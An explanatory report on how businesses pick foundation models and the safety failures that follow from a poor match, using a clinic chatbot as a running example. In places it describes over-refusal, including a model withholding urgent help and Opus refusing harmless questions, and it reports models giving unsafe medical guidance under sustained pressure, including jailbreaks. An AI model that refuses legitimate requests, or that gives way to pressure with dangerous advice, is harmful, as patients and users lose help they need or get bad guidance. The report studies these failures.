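# How businesses choose foundation models, and the safety failures that follow from a poor match

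## What is a business choosing when it chooses a model?

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model used as the base for many products. The organisation that trains it is its developer. Most businesses that offer an AI assistant to customers or staff are integrators, meaning they build a product around a developer's model rather than train their own. The model they choose shapes how the product behaves, including in ways they may not have considered, such as which questions it declines to answer.

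Suppose a clinic wants a chatbot that answers patients' questions out of hours. It has four broad options.

The clinic can choose among one developer's model tiers, which differ in size, price, speed and ability. OpenAI's *Models* page listed four main tiers in November 2026. The most capable, GPT-6 Astra, cost $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output (a token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word). The cheapest, GPT-6 Luna, cost a hundredth of that. The clinic can instead go to a rival such as Anthropic, which sells tiers called Fable, Opus, Sonnet and Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Claude models explained*, none of these tiers specialises in a subject; they differ in price, speed and how difficult a problem they can handle reliably.

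The clinic could also download an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can run and alter. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two of these. The smaller runs on a machine with 16GB of memory, so the clinic could keep patients' messages on site. Or it could use a medical version of an open model, which someone has fine-tuned by training it further on a smaller, specialised set of data. Google's MedGemma is a medical model meant to be fine-tuned further. Google DeepMind describes it as a starting point that needs validation and adaptation, and does not intend its outputs to inform diagnosis or treatment directly. OpenAI does not intend the gpt-oss models for diagnosis or treatment either. A chatbot for patients is uncomfortably close to the uses both companies exclude.

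On price, the clinic looks like a natural customer for the smallest tier because it expects many short, mostly routine questions. But short questions from patients can be hard. Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, used questions of the kind people type into search engines, such as how to treat a baby with a high fever. The right answer depends on the baby's age, which the question leaves out, because a feverish infant under three months old needs emergency care. Physicians graded the replies of four chatbots to 222 such questions, nearly all collected in late 2024, and judged 21.6% of Claude's replies and 43.2% of Llama's to be problematic. Those models are long out of date, and only one physician graded each question. Still, one well-known product gave problematic replies twice as often as another, which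 is a good reason to take the choice seriously.

The choice also gets harder to undo. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes how applications built around one model's quirks become costly to move to another.

### Why equal scores can hide different behaviour

Developers make a foundation model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch of predictions the training software adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct tokens more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has a great deal of knowledge and skill but no settled way of dealing with, for example, a patient who asks for a dangerous dose.

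After pretraining, developers train the model further. The most relevant part here is safety training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests and answer sensitive ones with care. In one common method, the developer has the model answer many such requests, scores the answers against a policy, and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers can also intervene earlier. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of the gpt-oss pretraining data before it taught the models to refuse.

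The scores that developers advertise mostly measure knowledge and reasoning. A medical exam question barely tests a model's safety training, because nothing in it calls for refusal or caution. Two models can therefore get the same exam score even though their developers wrote different safety policies, chose different training examples, and set different penalties for harmful answers and needless refusals.

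Two models that score almost the same on the first message of a safety test can differ widely later in the conversation. *TAF-MED* (Jamil and Schmitt, 2026) tested models on 500 three-message conversations. In the first message, a patient describes a serious condition, such as a dental abscess with facial swelling, announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, and asks for medication advice. The next two messages pursue the same aim in milder words, for example by asking what other people take. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to the first message in 20.0% and 20.4% of conversations. Of the conversations that each had begun safely, Claude Opus 4.6 went on to give unsafe guidance in 48.5% and GPT-5.4 in 67.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave fewer unsafe first replies than GPT-5.4 Mini, but it went on to give unsafe guidance in 96.2% of the conversations it had begun safely, compared with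 70.9% for GPT-5.4 Mini.

An automated grader produced these labels, and it agreed with two physicians on 94.3% of a sample. The percentages do not predict what a clinic's patients would encounter, because the conversations were scripted, both companies have since released newer models, and the researchers did not give the models the kind of instructions a clinic would write. But the results show that a clinic comparing only first replies would have judged these two models interchangeable.

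A medical model is not necessarily safer than a general one. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety under sustained pressure, compares a general model, Qwen3-8B, with a medical model made from it. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 after the medical fine-tuning, and a larger pair of models showed a bigger drop. Results were more mixed in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), where one medical family, UltraMedical, was consistently safer than its general counterparts while three others were less safe.

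*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (Doshi, 2026) compared three small medical models with three general ones on 200 real patient questions. Overall risk was about the same. Two of the medical models mentioned high-risk drugs less often in their advice but made more overconfident claims. I would not rely heavily on this pattern, because the AI graders agreed least on those two categories.

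Doshi also found, using a broader measure, that across 300 replies, how often a model got the facts wrong had almost no relation to how risky its wording was (a correlation of −0.065, where 0 means none). A clinic that checks only for accuracy would miss risky wording.

### Who controls what

Several parties stand between the developer who trains the model and the patient who reads its output. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) and Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* both map this chain, with slightly different labels. For the clinic, it looks roughly like this.

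| Actor | In the clinic's case | Controls | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google | Training data, safety training, the usage policy (its rules on who may use the model and for what), filters on its own service | Who the patients are and what the clinic has built around the model; after a download, almost any of the use |
| Hosting service | A cloud platform that runs the model, or a site that offers it for download | Which models it offers, and monitoring of the traffic it runs | How the developer trained the model; what happens to a downloaded copy |
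| Fine-tuner | The group that made a medical version | The extra training data, and so any change to the model's refusals | Much of how the original model came about; which products will use the new one |
| Integrator | The clinic, or its software supplier | Choice of model, written instructions, reference documents, filters, handover to staff | The details of training and safety training |
| End user | The patient | What to type, and whether to act on the reply | Nearly everything except the reply |

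One company can hold several of these roles. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out that OpenAI trains models, sells access to them and runs its own chatbot. One model can also reach the clinic by several routes. Anthropic's *Models overview*, for example, lists the company's own service alongside those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

Williams and colleagues argue that a fine-tuner with partial knowledge of the original model may weaken its safeguards without noticing. The developer, in turn, cannot foresee every modification that others will make. Neumann and Singh (2026) give an invented example of what can follow in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. An employee tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. A database adds recent messages about deadlines and late nights, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, an open-weight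 model writes a crisis response, and the passing complaint becomes a formal report. Nobody involved could see the whole chain, and a test of the language model alone would have found nothing wrong.

### Protections inside the model and around it

Model-level safeguards are behaviours trained into the model, such as refusing to help with a poisoning. They are part of the model's parameters, so the clinic gets them whether it rents the model or downloads it, unless fine-tuning has eroded them. System-level safeguards are added around the model and include filters on inputs and outputs, monitoring for abuse, and the power to cut off an account.

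If the clinic uses a developer's own service, it gets the model's trained behaviour and whatever system-level protections the developer runs there. Because those protections serve a very wide range of customers, they are unlikely to include a rule to show the emergency number whenever someone mentions chest pain. Partnership on AI assigns safety measures for a particular use to the fine-tuner and the application's builder.

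If the clinic downloads gpt-oss, it gets only the model's trained behaviour. OpenAI warns in the model card that businesses may have to add their own safeguards to replicate the protections around the models it serves itself. The clinic would have to filter messages, monitor conversations and give patients a way to report bad advice. OpenAI offers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of downloadable models that check text against a written policy, but the clinic would still have to write that policy and decide what happens when a message breaks it. OpenAI also cannot withdraw a downloaded model if someone finds a serious flaw.

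Renting an open-weight model from a hosting service falls in between. The host can monitor what it runs, as an application's builder can, but the clinic would need to ask which protections are switched on.

The same underlying model can therefore come in quite different packages. Anthropic sells one model as Claude Mythos, for trusted organisations doing sensitive security and biology work, and as Claude Fable, with additional safeguards, for the general public. A business chooses a set of abilities, a trained way of handling sensitive requests, and some level of safeguards around both.

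### Three ways to get a poor match

A mismatch is a gap between what a deployment needs from a model and what the chosen model does. It takes three main forms.

A business may choose a model that isn't capable enough for its work. At their highest reasoning setting, the larger and smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models scored 92.5% and 91.7% on a 2025 mathematics competition. On HealthBench, which grades realistic health conversations, the larger scored 57.6 and the smaller 42.5. On the benchmark's hardest conversations, they scored 30.0 and 10.8. A clinic that chose the smaller model because of its mathematics score would save money on hardware but get a model that is much worse at handling health conversations.

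A model's safeguards may be too weak, or may suit users other than the business's own. A model that readily gives drug doses may serve a hospital pharmacist well, but the same information is dangerous for a patient who has just said they plan to treat a spreading infection at home.

A model may also refuse a legitimate request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called over-refusal. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets might ask how many would be dangerous, and a model that classifies this as a question about deliberate poisoning could withhold urgent help. Partnership on AI notes that decisions about which topics trigger a refusal can have unforeseen effects on downstream products. The clinic can easily replace one mismatch with another, since a stricter filter on questions about doses will also block the parent's question.

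Many failures have causes other than a poor choice of model. If someone extracts instructions for making a drug by using a jailbreak, a prompt written to make a model answer what it would normally refuse, that is misuse. Partnership on AI separates such deliberate wrongdoing from reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed decisions. A careless choice of model belongs in the second category, but the two can overlap. Any public chatbot will attract some jailbreaks, so a clinic that picks a model with little resistance to them has also chosen badly, whoever is legally responsible.

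A better model may not fix an ordinary software fault. If the booking system shows one patient another's appointment, or the chatbot draws on a leaflet that the clinic withdrew last year, a better model may repeat the error. Anthropic recommends starting with its most capable generally available model partly because a smaller one makes it harder to tell a failure of the model from a failure of the setup. This suggests that a clinic could roughly check the cause by replaying the failed conversation with a stronger model and changing nothing else. If the reply improves, the choice of model probably contributed; if not, the setup may be at fault, or all the available models may share the weakness. Jamil and Schmitt found no model that stayed safe throughout. The steadiest of the eight, Grok 4.3, still gave unsafe guidance later in 24.4% of the conversations it had begun safely, so a clinic could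 have picked the best model on that test and still needed its own protections.

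## How do businesses choose models in practice?

A clinic could compare how several models handle sensitive questions before it picks one, but many businesses seem to check this only after they have chosen. *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 18 developers who build software on models that others have trained, a survey of 86 such developers, and a classification of 874 recorded AI incidents by type of failure. It concludes that these developers worry about safety but often do too little about it when they prepare a project and select a model.

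Of the 18 interviewees, 14 described testing a model's safety, and 11 described refining the model or the system around it until the results were good enough. Far fewer described work that would have helped them choose a model. Five had studied information about the model, such as research papers and test results, and three had worked out who their users were and what information was sensitive for those users. Eight relied on the model's supplier to follow good safety practice, often because they trusted its reputation.

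A team that tests a model after choosing it can still switch if it dislikes the results, and Gao and colleagues list switching among the fixes that interviewees used. But if the team tests only that model, it won't discover that another model would have handled the same requests better. Teams' tests also varied a lot. One interviewee's team picked some questions at random and checked whether the replies were safe, while others combined automated scores with human review.

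The finding about selection rests on the 18 interviews alone. Gao and colleagues asked survey respondents only about practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, so they did not ask about studying a model's documentation or its users' sensitivities. Interviewees may also have done these things without mentioning them in an hour's conversation. The researchers recruited 13 interviewees by contacting 667 users of Hugging Face, a site where people share and download models, and the other five through their own network. Such a sample would be unlikely to include a clinic manager who buys a finished chatbot from a software supplier.

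Builders in the survey rated each of eight safety concerns out of five for importance, and the averages ranged from 4.21 to 4.56. The lowest average was for irresponsible or unintended use of the software, such as relying on its output without checking it. Because respondents rated the concerns one at a time, they could call all of them important, so the scores don't show what they would give up for a lower price.

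That kind of use appeared in 30.9% of the 874 incidents. Unreliable models appeared in 50.3%, harmful, biased or inappropriate output in 32.4%, and malicious use in 27.7%. The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several failures. The incidents involve AI of every kind, including self-driving cars that ran red lights. The researchers did not trace any incident back to a choice of model, so the figures can't show how often businesses choose badly. They do suggest that builders underrate the ways people will misuse or over-trust a product, which are hard to foresee without first asking who the users will be.

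### How three media organisations chose

*Adding Value with Foundation Models* (Tacoma, Laneuville and colleagues, 2025) examines the choice more closely, following three Dutch media organisations over about three months. A press agency wanted to match experts to news stories, a public broadcaster wanted searchable transcripts of parliamentary debates, and a subtitling company with about 40 employees needed a model that could follow Flemish speech.

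All three organisations started by identifying the input and output their task required, such as speech in and text out, then searched sites like Hugging Face for models that matched. They often narrowed the list with leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on shared tests. (Formal ranking methods such as HugSelect also exist.) Some uses also required exact timings in a transcript, and the organisations preferred multilingual models even when they needed only one language at first.

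The organisations generally chose smaller models, mainly to save money. They knew that smaller models tended to perform worse, but these ran faster, needed less storage, and let the organisations build confidence before spending more. Choosing a supplier was harder. Large technology companies offered strong models with good documentation and support, but the organisations worried about what would happen to their data and whether an update might change their application's behaviour. They read the licences and contracts but still found the consequences difficult to judge. Open models would have given them more control but also more work, and the proprietary models were already producing promising results.

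The organisations considered safety before and after choosing a model. Beforehand, they looked for tasks that were worth automating but not so prominent that errors might harm the organisation. Afterwards, they added filters and fixed rules to catch severe errors. They also developed their own tests, because they did not think public benchmarks could show how well a model would do their particular job. Tacoma and colleagues do not list a model's handling of sensitive requests among the factors the organisations weighed, and the interviewees barely mentioned regulation.

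That may have been sensible for these uses, since a model that turns speech into text rarely needs to refuse anything. The organisations also took a shortcut by starting with clean, simple data, such as recordings of a single male voice. They acknowledged that this left out much of the variety they would eventually face. A clinic that chose a model using neatly worded questions from calm adults would have the same problem, with worse consequences.

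Tacoma and colleagues interviewed only four people, and none of the organisations had finished its application by the last interview. The interviewees were still planning some of the testing and maintenance they described.

### Where safety ranks

Neither research team asked buyers to rank safety against price, speed, quality and data control, so any ranking is an inference. The three media organisations put the ability to do the task first. They chose the size of the model largely on price and speed, and data control weighed heavily in their choice of supplier. They treated harmful output mostly as something to catch later.

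Executives who spoke to reporters in 2026 named similar criteria. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Fitz Nowlan of the software company SmartBear said open-weight models were attractive because they could cut costs and delays, and reduce the risk of SmartBear's own supplier launching a competing product. Harman Kaur of the cybersecurity software company Tanium was comparing performance and working out what governance an open model would need. Kaur was unsure about offering customers a Chinese model, even though the Chinese models tended to perform better.

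Businesses seem to care more about data control than any other kind of safety. The chief executive of Ollama writes in *I'm the cofounder of the world's largest platform to run open models* (Morgan, 2026) that business leaders ask where their data goes, who can see it, and how long the supplier keeps it. Ollama's software lets companies run models on their own machines, so Morgan has a commercial reason to stress these questions. But Kulp also reports strong interest in open models from finance and healthcare, where companies often need to keep data in-house.

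Security specialists also worry about cheap Chinese models, and one warned in Fortune (2026) that start-ups using them could expose their code and their users' data to foreign surveillance. The risk depends partly on where the model runs, since a business can download a Chinese model and keep the data on its own computers.

None of this shows how the model will respond to the people who use it. A clinic could keep every message on its own premises, and its model could still give bad advice to the parent of a feverish baby.

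### The cost pressure of 2026

AI bills at many companies rose much faster than planned in 2026. Uber spent its annual AI budget in the first three months of the year, according to Gergely in *The Pulse*. Tinder's spending rose from a rate of about $1 million a year in January to $10 million a year in July. The Tinder figures come from a September Financial Times story, which 이 (2026) summarised in Korean in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*. Tinder responded by using open-weight models for some requests from non-technical users.

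AT&T, the American telecoms company, has gone further, raising open models' share of its AI use from 20% in May to 40% by early September, according to Tan (2026) in *Corporate America is getting hooked on open-source AI*. The company, which processes 45 billion tokens a day, told Tan that it was saving up to 80% on AI costs compared with earlier in the year. Tan reports that it plans to raise the open share to 70% within a year. AT&T adapts open models to transcribe calls and help with customer service. It has studied Chinese models but told Tan that it wasn't using them.

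AT&T also began using software that sends each request to a suitable model. On some advanced tasks, including coding, its costs fell by as much as 56% while measured quality fell by 2%, according to Gergely. A 2% drop would hardly matter in summaries that programmers read and correct. In customer service, the same average drop could come from slightly clumsier wording in every reply or from serious mistakes in a few conversations, and a company would need to read individual replies to find out which.

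Other companies report larger savings. Pinterest trains open models further on its own data, and its chief executive says they cost less than 8% as much per transaction as comparable closed models. Pinterest says they also do its work better. The start-up Lindy moved all its traffic to a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek that cost a tenth as much. Its founder called this "a very, very simple business decision" in WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models*.

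Businesses can also cut their bills without changing supplier. At a September conference covered in The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers credited cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI, as well as open models, with controlling costs.

By some measures, the use of open-weight models has grown sharply. On Vercel's gateway, which passes requests from applications to many different models, open-weight models handled 7% of tokens in December 2025 and 56% in August 2026 (Gillin, 2026, *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI*). Among business customers of the data company Databricks, the share of open-weight models rose from 7.3% in July to 30.9% in November (Blake, 2026, *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises*).

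The shift to open-weight models is smaller in spending than in tokens, because businesses give cheap models a lot of high-volume work. *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of Vercel's tokens in August but only 14% of estimated spending. These figures imply that the average token from a closed model cost nearly eight times as much as one from an open-weight model.

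The move to open-weight models also looks smaller when measured by customers. Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) put these models at 29% of tokens in June. That month, only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running one in a live product, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Ramp, which tracks its business customers' spending, found slower growth. Among customers that spent money on AI, the share paying for services that provide open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5% in January to 6.1% in July, Fortune (2026) reports. That count could miss companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. Even so, a fairly small number of heavy users probably accounts for much of the growth.

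### What a cheaper model costs

On December 1, 2026, Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model that it presents as an American alternative to Chinese ones. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which completed 85% (The Rundown AI, *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, 2026).

Suppose Opus costs $1 per task and Ergo costs 10 cents. Over 100 tasks, Ergo saves the buyer $90 but fails 20 more times. Ergo is therefore the better buy only if each extra failure costs less than $4.50 to fix.

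Coding suits this calculation because a programmer can often run the code and see that it doesn't work. A buyer could give every task to Ergo first and pass only the 35 failures to Opus, for a total of $45. The clinic can't easily do this, because a parent may not realise that an answer about a fever is wrong, and the clinic then wouldn't know which questions to send to the better model. A child could die because of a single wrong answer. A coding test also doesn't measure how either model handles sensitive requests.

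Ergo is only one example from a range of prices. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the best open model three points behind the closed leader on a broad index of ability, at 60% of its price. A buyer who wants an open-weight model can therefore pay more for a stronger one.

### Why safety is easy to leave out

A business sees the saving from a cheaper model on its next bill, but the harm from a poor match may come months later and often affect someone else. If a patient follows bad advice and ends up in hospital, the clinic may never learn that its chatbot played a part. Even if it does, it may try to pass the responsibility on. One interviewee told Gao and colleagues that disclaimers were a way to avoid responsibility for safety failures.

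The media organisations' search for low-risk tasks has a similar weakness. They asked whether an error could damage the organisation. That is a reasonable business question, but it covers harm to the public only when the harm leads to a complaint, a lawsuit or bad publicity for the business.

Safety is also much harder to measure than price. One interviewee told Gao and colleagues, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough." In their survey, 85% of respondents agreed that missing tests and benchmarks were a problem, and respondents also rated poor documentation among the biggest obstacles. A buyer comparing two models may therefore have exact prices, several capability scores, and almost no information about how either model would behave with the buyer's own users.

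Four interviewees filled some of the gap by treating the popularity of a model, software library or dataset as a sign of quality. This is partly reasonable, because thousands of users are likely to find an obvious fault, but the faults they find are the ones that matter in their own work. DeepSeek's V4 Flash processed more tokens than any other model on Vercel's gateway in July. That is good evidence that it was useful for many applications at its price, but very weak evidence that it would recognise a medical emergency.

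Different people also often pay for, choose and test the model. One of Ollama's customers, a financial technology company, used up 60% of its annual budget three months into a contract with a leading developer. Morgan writes that 85% of the spending came from engineers who defaulted to the most expensive models. Someone else had to pay for the engineers' choice. An executive under orders to cut costs can do the opposite, picking the cheapest acceptable model and leaving another team to deal with its behaviour. Neither the engineers nor the executive would have much reason to ask which model suits the users.

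In a small company, one person may do all three jobs. That person deals with both the costs and the consequences of the choice, but may still lack time or expertise. In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a shortage of staff made safety work difficult, and 74% said the same about money and time. One interviewee's team had no safety specialist.

### When it makes sense to start with cost

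Many businesses can reasonably reply that most corporate work does not need the smartest model, as Axios argues in *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Dhruv Amin, co-founder of a company that makes an app-building tool, told Gillin that using leading models for everything was like "chartering a jet to cross the street". If a model sorts support tickets or summarises code, someone usually loses a few minutes to a mistake. Spending ten times as much to prevent a few of those mistakes would waste money that the business could put into testing or staff.

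Some safety concerns matter less for certain tasks. Nowlan accepts that a Chinese model may carry political biases from its developer's environment, but SmartBear is testing such models for technical jobs, such as choosing which software tool to run next, where Nowlan thinks those biases would do little damage. Although cost prompted this judgement, it concerns how well a model suits a task.

Uber starts with cost when choosing a model, but it also checks quality by testing the available models every week on real work, updating the tests as it goes. In its comparison of code reviews, the most expensive open-weight model cost $0.30 per review, while closed models cost between $0.50 and $2.50. Regular testing gives Uber a fair chance of noticing when a cheap model stops being good enough for a particular job.

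Anthropic advises buyers to start with its most capable model, while OpenAI's hundredfold price range gives them a reason to start with a cheap one. A business that tests carefully on its own work could start at either end and arrive at the same model. In the meantime, starting high wastes some money and starting low produces more errors. Starting low is fine if staff catch those errors during a trial, but not if the business saves money by leaving customers to find them.

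The clinic would do better to follow the media organisations' example and decide how much damage an error could do before it looks at prices, counting harm to patients as well as to itself. A wrong answer about parking wastes a few minutes of a patient's time, and almost any cheap model could handle that question. But patients will type questions about parking and feverish babies into the same box, so the clinic has to choose a model that can handle both or find a reliable way to send the dangerous questions elsewhere.

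## What goes wrong when the model is not capable enough for the job?

When a question is too hard for a model, the model usually answers it anyway. It writes by predicting likely tokens, so it can produce a smooth, confident paragraph even when its facts are wrong. A patient who gets that paragraph from a clinic's chatbot can't tell that the question needed a more capable model.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) examined how 18 recent models behaved when they got simple questions wrong. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of these cases. They expressed doubt or offered alternatives more often. Anthropic's models did so on 39% of the questions they failed, Google's on 14% and OpenAI's on 7%. The researchers did not check how often the models hedged when they were right, so it's unclear whether the doubt was a useful warning. A clinic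 that wants to use a cheap model for easy questions and a better one for hard questions can't rely on the cheap one to flag the questions it gets wrong.

### Being right once and being right every time

Kelly and colleagues wrote questions that people find easy but that at least one leading model got wrong. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a question only if at least three out of four people solved it. They also wrote variants that changed details such as names or layout. The final test has 544 questions, in 136 groups of four.

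Each model answered every question six times. The researchers used these answers to calculate how often a model would get a whole group right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 86% on this stricter measure. They could nearly always answer at least one question in a group correctly, so a buyer who tried a few questions could easily miss the lapses.

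The gap was much wider for some cheaper models.

| Model | Right on a single try | Right all 16 times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 92.5% | 68.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 91.7% | 67.6% |
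| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 83.6% | 41.6% |

Luna, which costs a hundredth as much as Astra, did especially badly on tasks that included arithmetic, sorting and following strict formatting instructions. It got everything right in 30.0% of the groups of these tasks, compared with 92.5% for Astra. The smallest models also made most of the mistakes in simple written procedures. In about a third of these, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote down a different one.

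More expensive models did not always score higher. Google's mid-range Neon outscored its flagship Carbon, and Sonnet outscored Opus, partly because Opus refused some harmless questions. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Mistakes in reading images made up 73% of all wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position or direction, or miscounted objects. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with images than with text. Turning Carbon's reasoning down from high to low cut its score on mathematical and rule-following tasks from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

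People found the visual questions easiest, so a clinic's staff might not think to test a model on them. A parent whose toddler has swallowed some tablets could photograph the half-empty pack and ask how many are missing. A model that can explain the drug's chemistry might still miscount the tablets.

These scores don't predict how often a model will fail in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately chose questions that trip models up. Most of the visual questions also used AI-generated images. People got 90.8% of the original questions right on a single try, but nobody tested whether they could do so repeatedly.

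### The arithmetic of fifty steps

Small differences in reliability matter more for an AI agent, a model that carries out a task through a series of actions such as searching records and changing bookings. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and one mistake ruins the task, it completes a *t*-step task with probability *p^t*.

An agent that is 99% reliable at each step completes a 50-step task about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605), while one that is 97% reliable completes it only about 22% of the time (0.97^50 ≈ 0.218). A buyer comparing the two agents on single steps would see a difference of two percentage points.

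Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how long a task can be before the chance of success falls to a chosen rate *s*. The answer is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the chance of getting each step right. At 99% reliability per step, the chance of success falls to 50% after about 69 steps, and at 97% it does so after about 23. An agent that had to finish 50-step tasks 99% of the time could make only about one mistake in every 5,000 steps.

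The calculation assumes that every step is equally reliable, that errors are independent, and that the agent never recovers from a mistake, none of which is true of real agents.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether models stay equally reliable over many steps. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each, then showed it one word at a time and had it keep a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. When the researchers inserted mistakes into the earlier conversation, the models made more new ones. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, but inserted mistakes still made them less accurate. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect.

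Making a task longer can make its first steps harder. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports four experiments in which two open models did the same first steps as part of a shorter or a longer task. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the longer version every time, and the extra material in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop. A business that tests an agent on short tasks may therefore overestimate how well it will handle long ones, even after multiplying the success rates of the individual steps.

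Errors also aren't spread evenly. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate over the course of a task, with length measured by the time a person would need. If so, the tasks an agent completes 80% of the time would be about a third as long as those it completes half the time. The evaluation group METR had found in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) that they were only a sixth to a quarter as long. Ord has since concluded that an agent's failure rate probably falls as a task goes on, but Zhao shows that the same pattern could appear simply because some tasks are harder than others.

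If an agent always fails on certain tasks, the business can identify those tasks and give them to staff. If it fails at random, trying again may work, provided that something detects the failure.

Catching and correcting mistakes can improve the odds considerably. If a check after each step fixes nine out of ten of the 97% agent's mistakes, the agent's effective reliability rises to 99.7% per step, and it completes 50 steps about 86% of the time, well ahead of the 99% agent working unchecked. Software can check a booking by confirming that the appointment exists, but an automatic check on advice about a fever is much harder to build.

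How much reliability a business needs also depends on whether a person reviews the output before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue that an agent with a 90% success rate can be useful when a person reviews its work, but may be unacceptable working alone if nobody can predict which tasks it will get wrong.

### A larger model can make different mistakes

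Moving to a higher-tier model doesn't reduce every kind of error. In *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology*, Ejaz, Peña and Herbold (2026) asked models to judge 4,618 definitions from an international standard, along with altered versions that had a few words swapped or a key phrase missing. Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 74.6% of the correct definitions, while the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 accepted 22.2%. But Opus caught 63.0% of the altered definitions, while Sonnet caught 92.1%.

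A business using Sonnet to check documents would waste a lot of time on false alarms, while one using Opus would miss more than a third of the errors. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Opus reasoned before answering and Sonnet did not. With reasoning off for both, OpenAI's small GPT-5 Nano accepted 32.9% of correct definitions, compared with 16.3% for the larger GPT-5.2, and caught 89.6% of altered ones, compared with 96.2%.

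Knowing more about a subject can make it harder for a model to spot an omission. One altered definition described a backup component that stays off until a failure occurs, but left out that the failure must be in the primary component. GPT-5.2, with reasoning on, supplied the missing detail in its explanation and then accepted the incomplete definition. A model checking the clinic's leaflets might likewise accept a dosing instruction that was missing the words "for adults".

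Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, when agents attempted the same task five times. Their consistency measure gave full marks to an agent that failed every time, whereas Kelly and colleagues counted only correct answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, which is why the two sets of results seem to conflict. A small model can be very predictable because it consistently fails at the job, but a business can still plan around predictable failure. In Rabanser and colleagues' tests, larger models were generally better at estimating how likely they were to be right and at handling reworded instructions.

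### Whisper in hospitals

In 2024, many hospitals and clinics were using a transcription tool built on Whisper, OpenAI's open-weight speech-to-text model. In the model card, OpenAI had warned that transcripts may include words nobody spoke, urged businesses to test the model in their own setting, and recommended against using it where inaccuracy could seriously affect outcomes. The card doesn't mention hospitals, but keeping medical records fits that description well.

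The company Nabla fine-tuned Whisper on medical language and built a tool that transcribed and summarised consultations. More than 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using it by October 2024, according to *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* (Burke and Schellmann, 2024). Nabla estimated that the tool had transcribed seven million medical visits.

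Allison Koenecke of Cornell University and colleagues ran more than 13,000 short clips of speech through Whisper. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, according to *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026). One transcript included a non-existent medicine, "hyperactivated antibiotics". In another, a speaker described a boy taking an umbrella, and Whisper added that the boy had killed people.

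Whisper invented text more often in recordings with long pauses, according to *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026). OpenAI attributes the invented text to Whisper trying to predict the next word as well as transcribe the sound. This makes Whisper a poor fit for medical consultations, where doctor and patient may stop talking during an examination. A buyer who tested Whisper only on continuous speech could have found it excellent and missed this weakness.

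The 1% figure comes from research clips and the original Whisper, so we can't use it to estimate how many of Nabla's seven million transcripts contained invented text. Burke and Schellmann did not report any harm to patients, and they noted that the effects were hard to trace because appointments are confidential.

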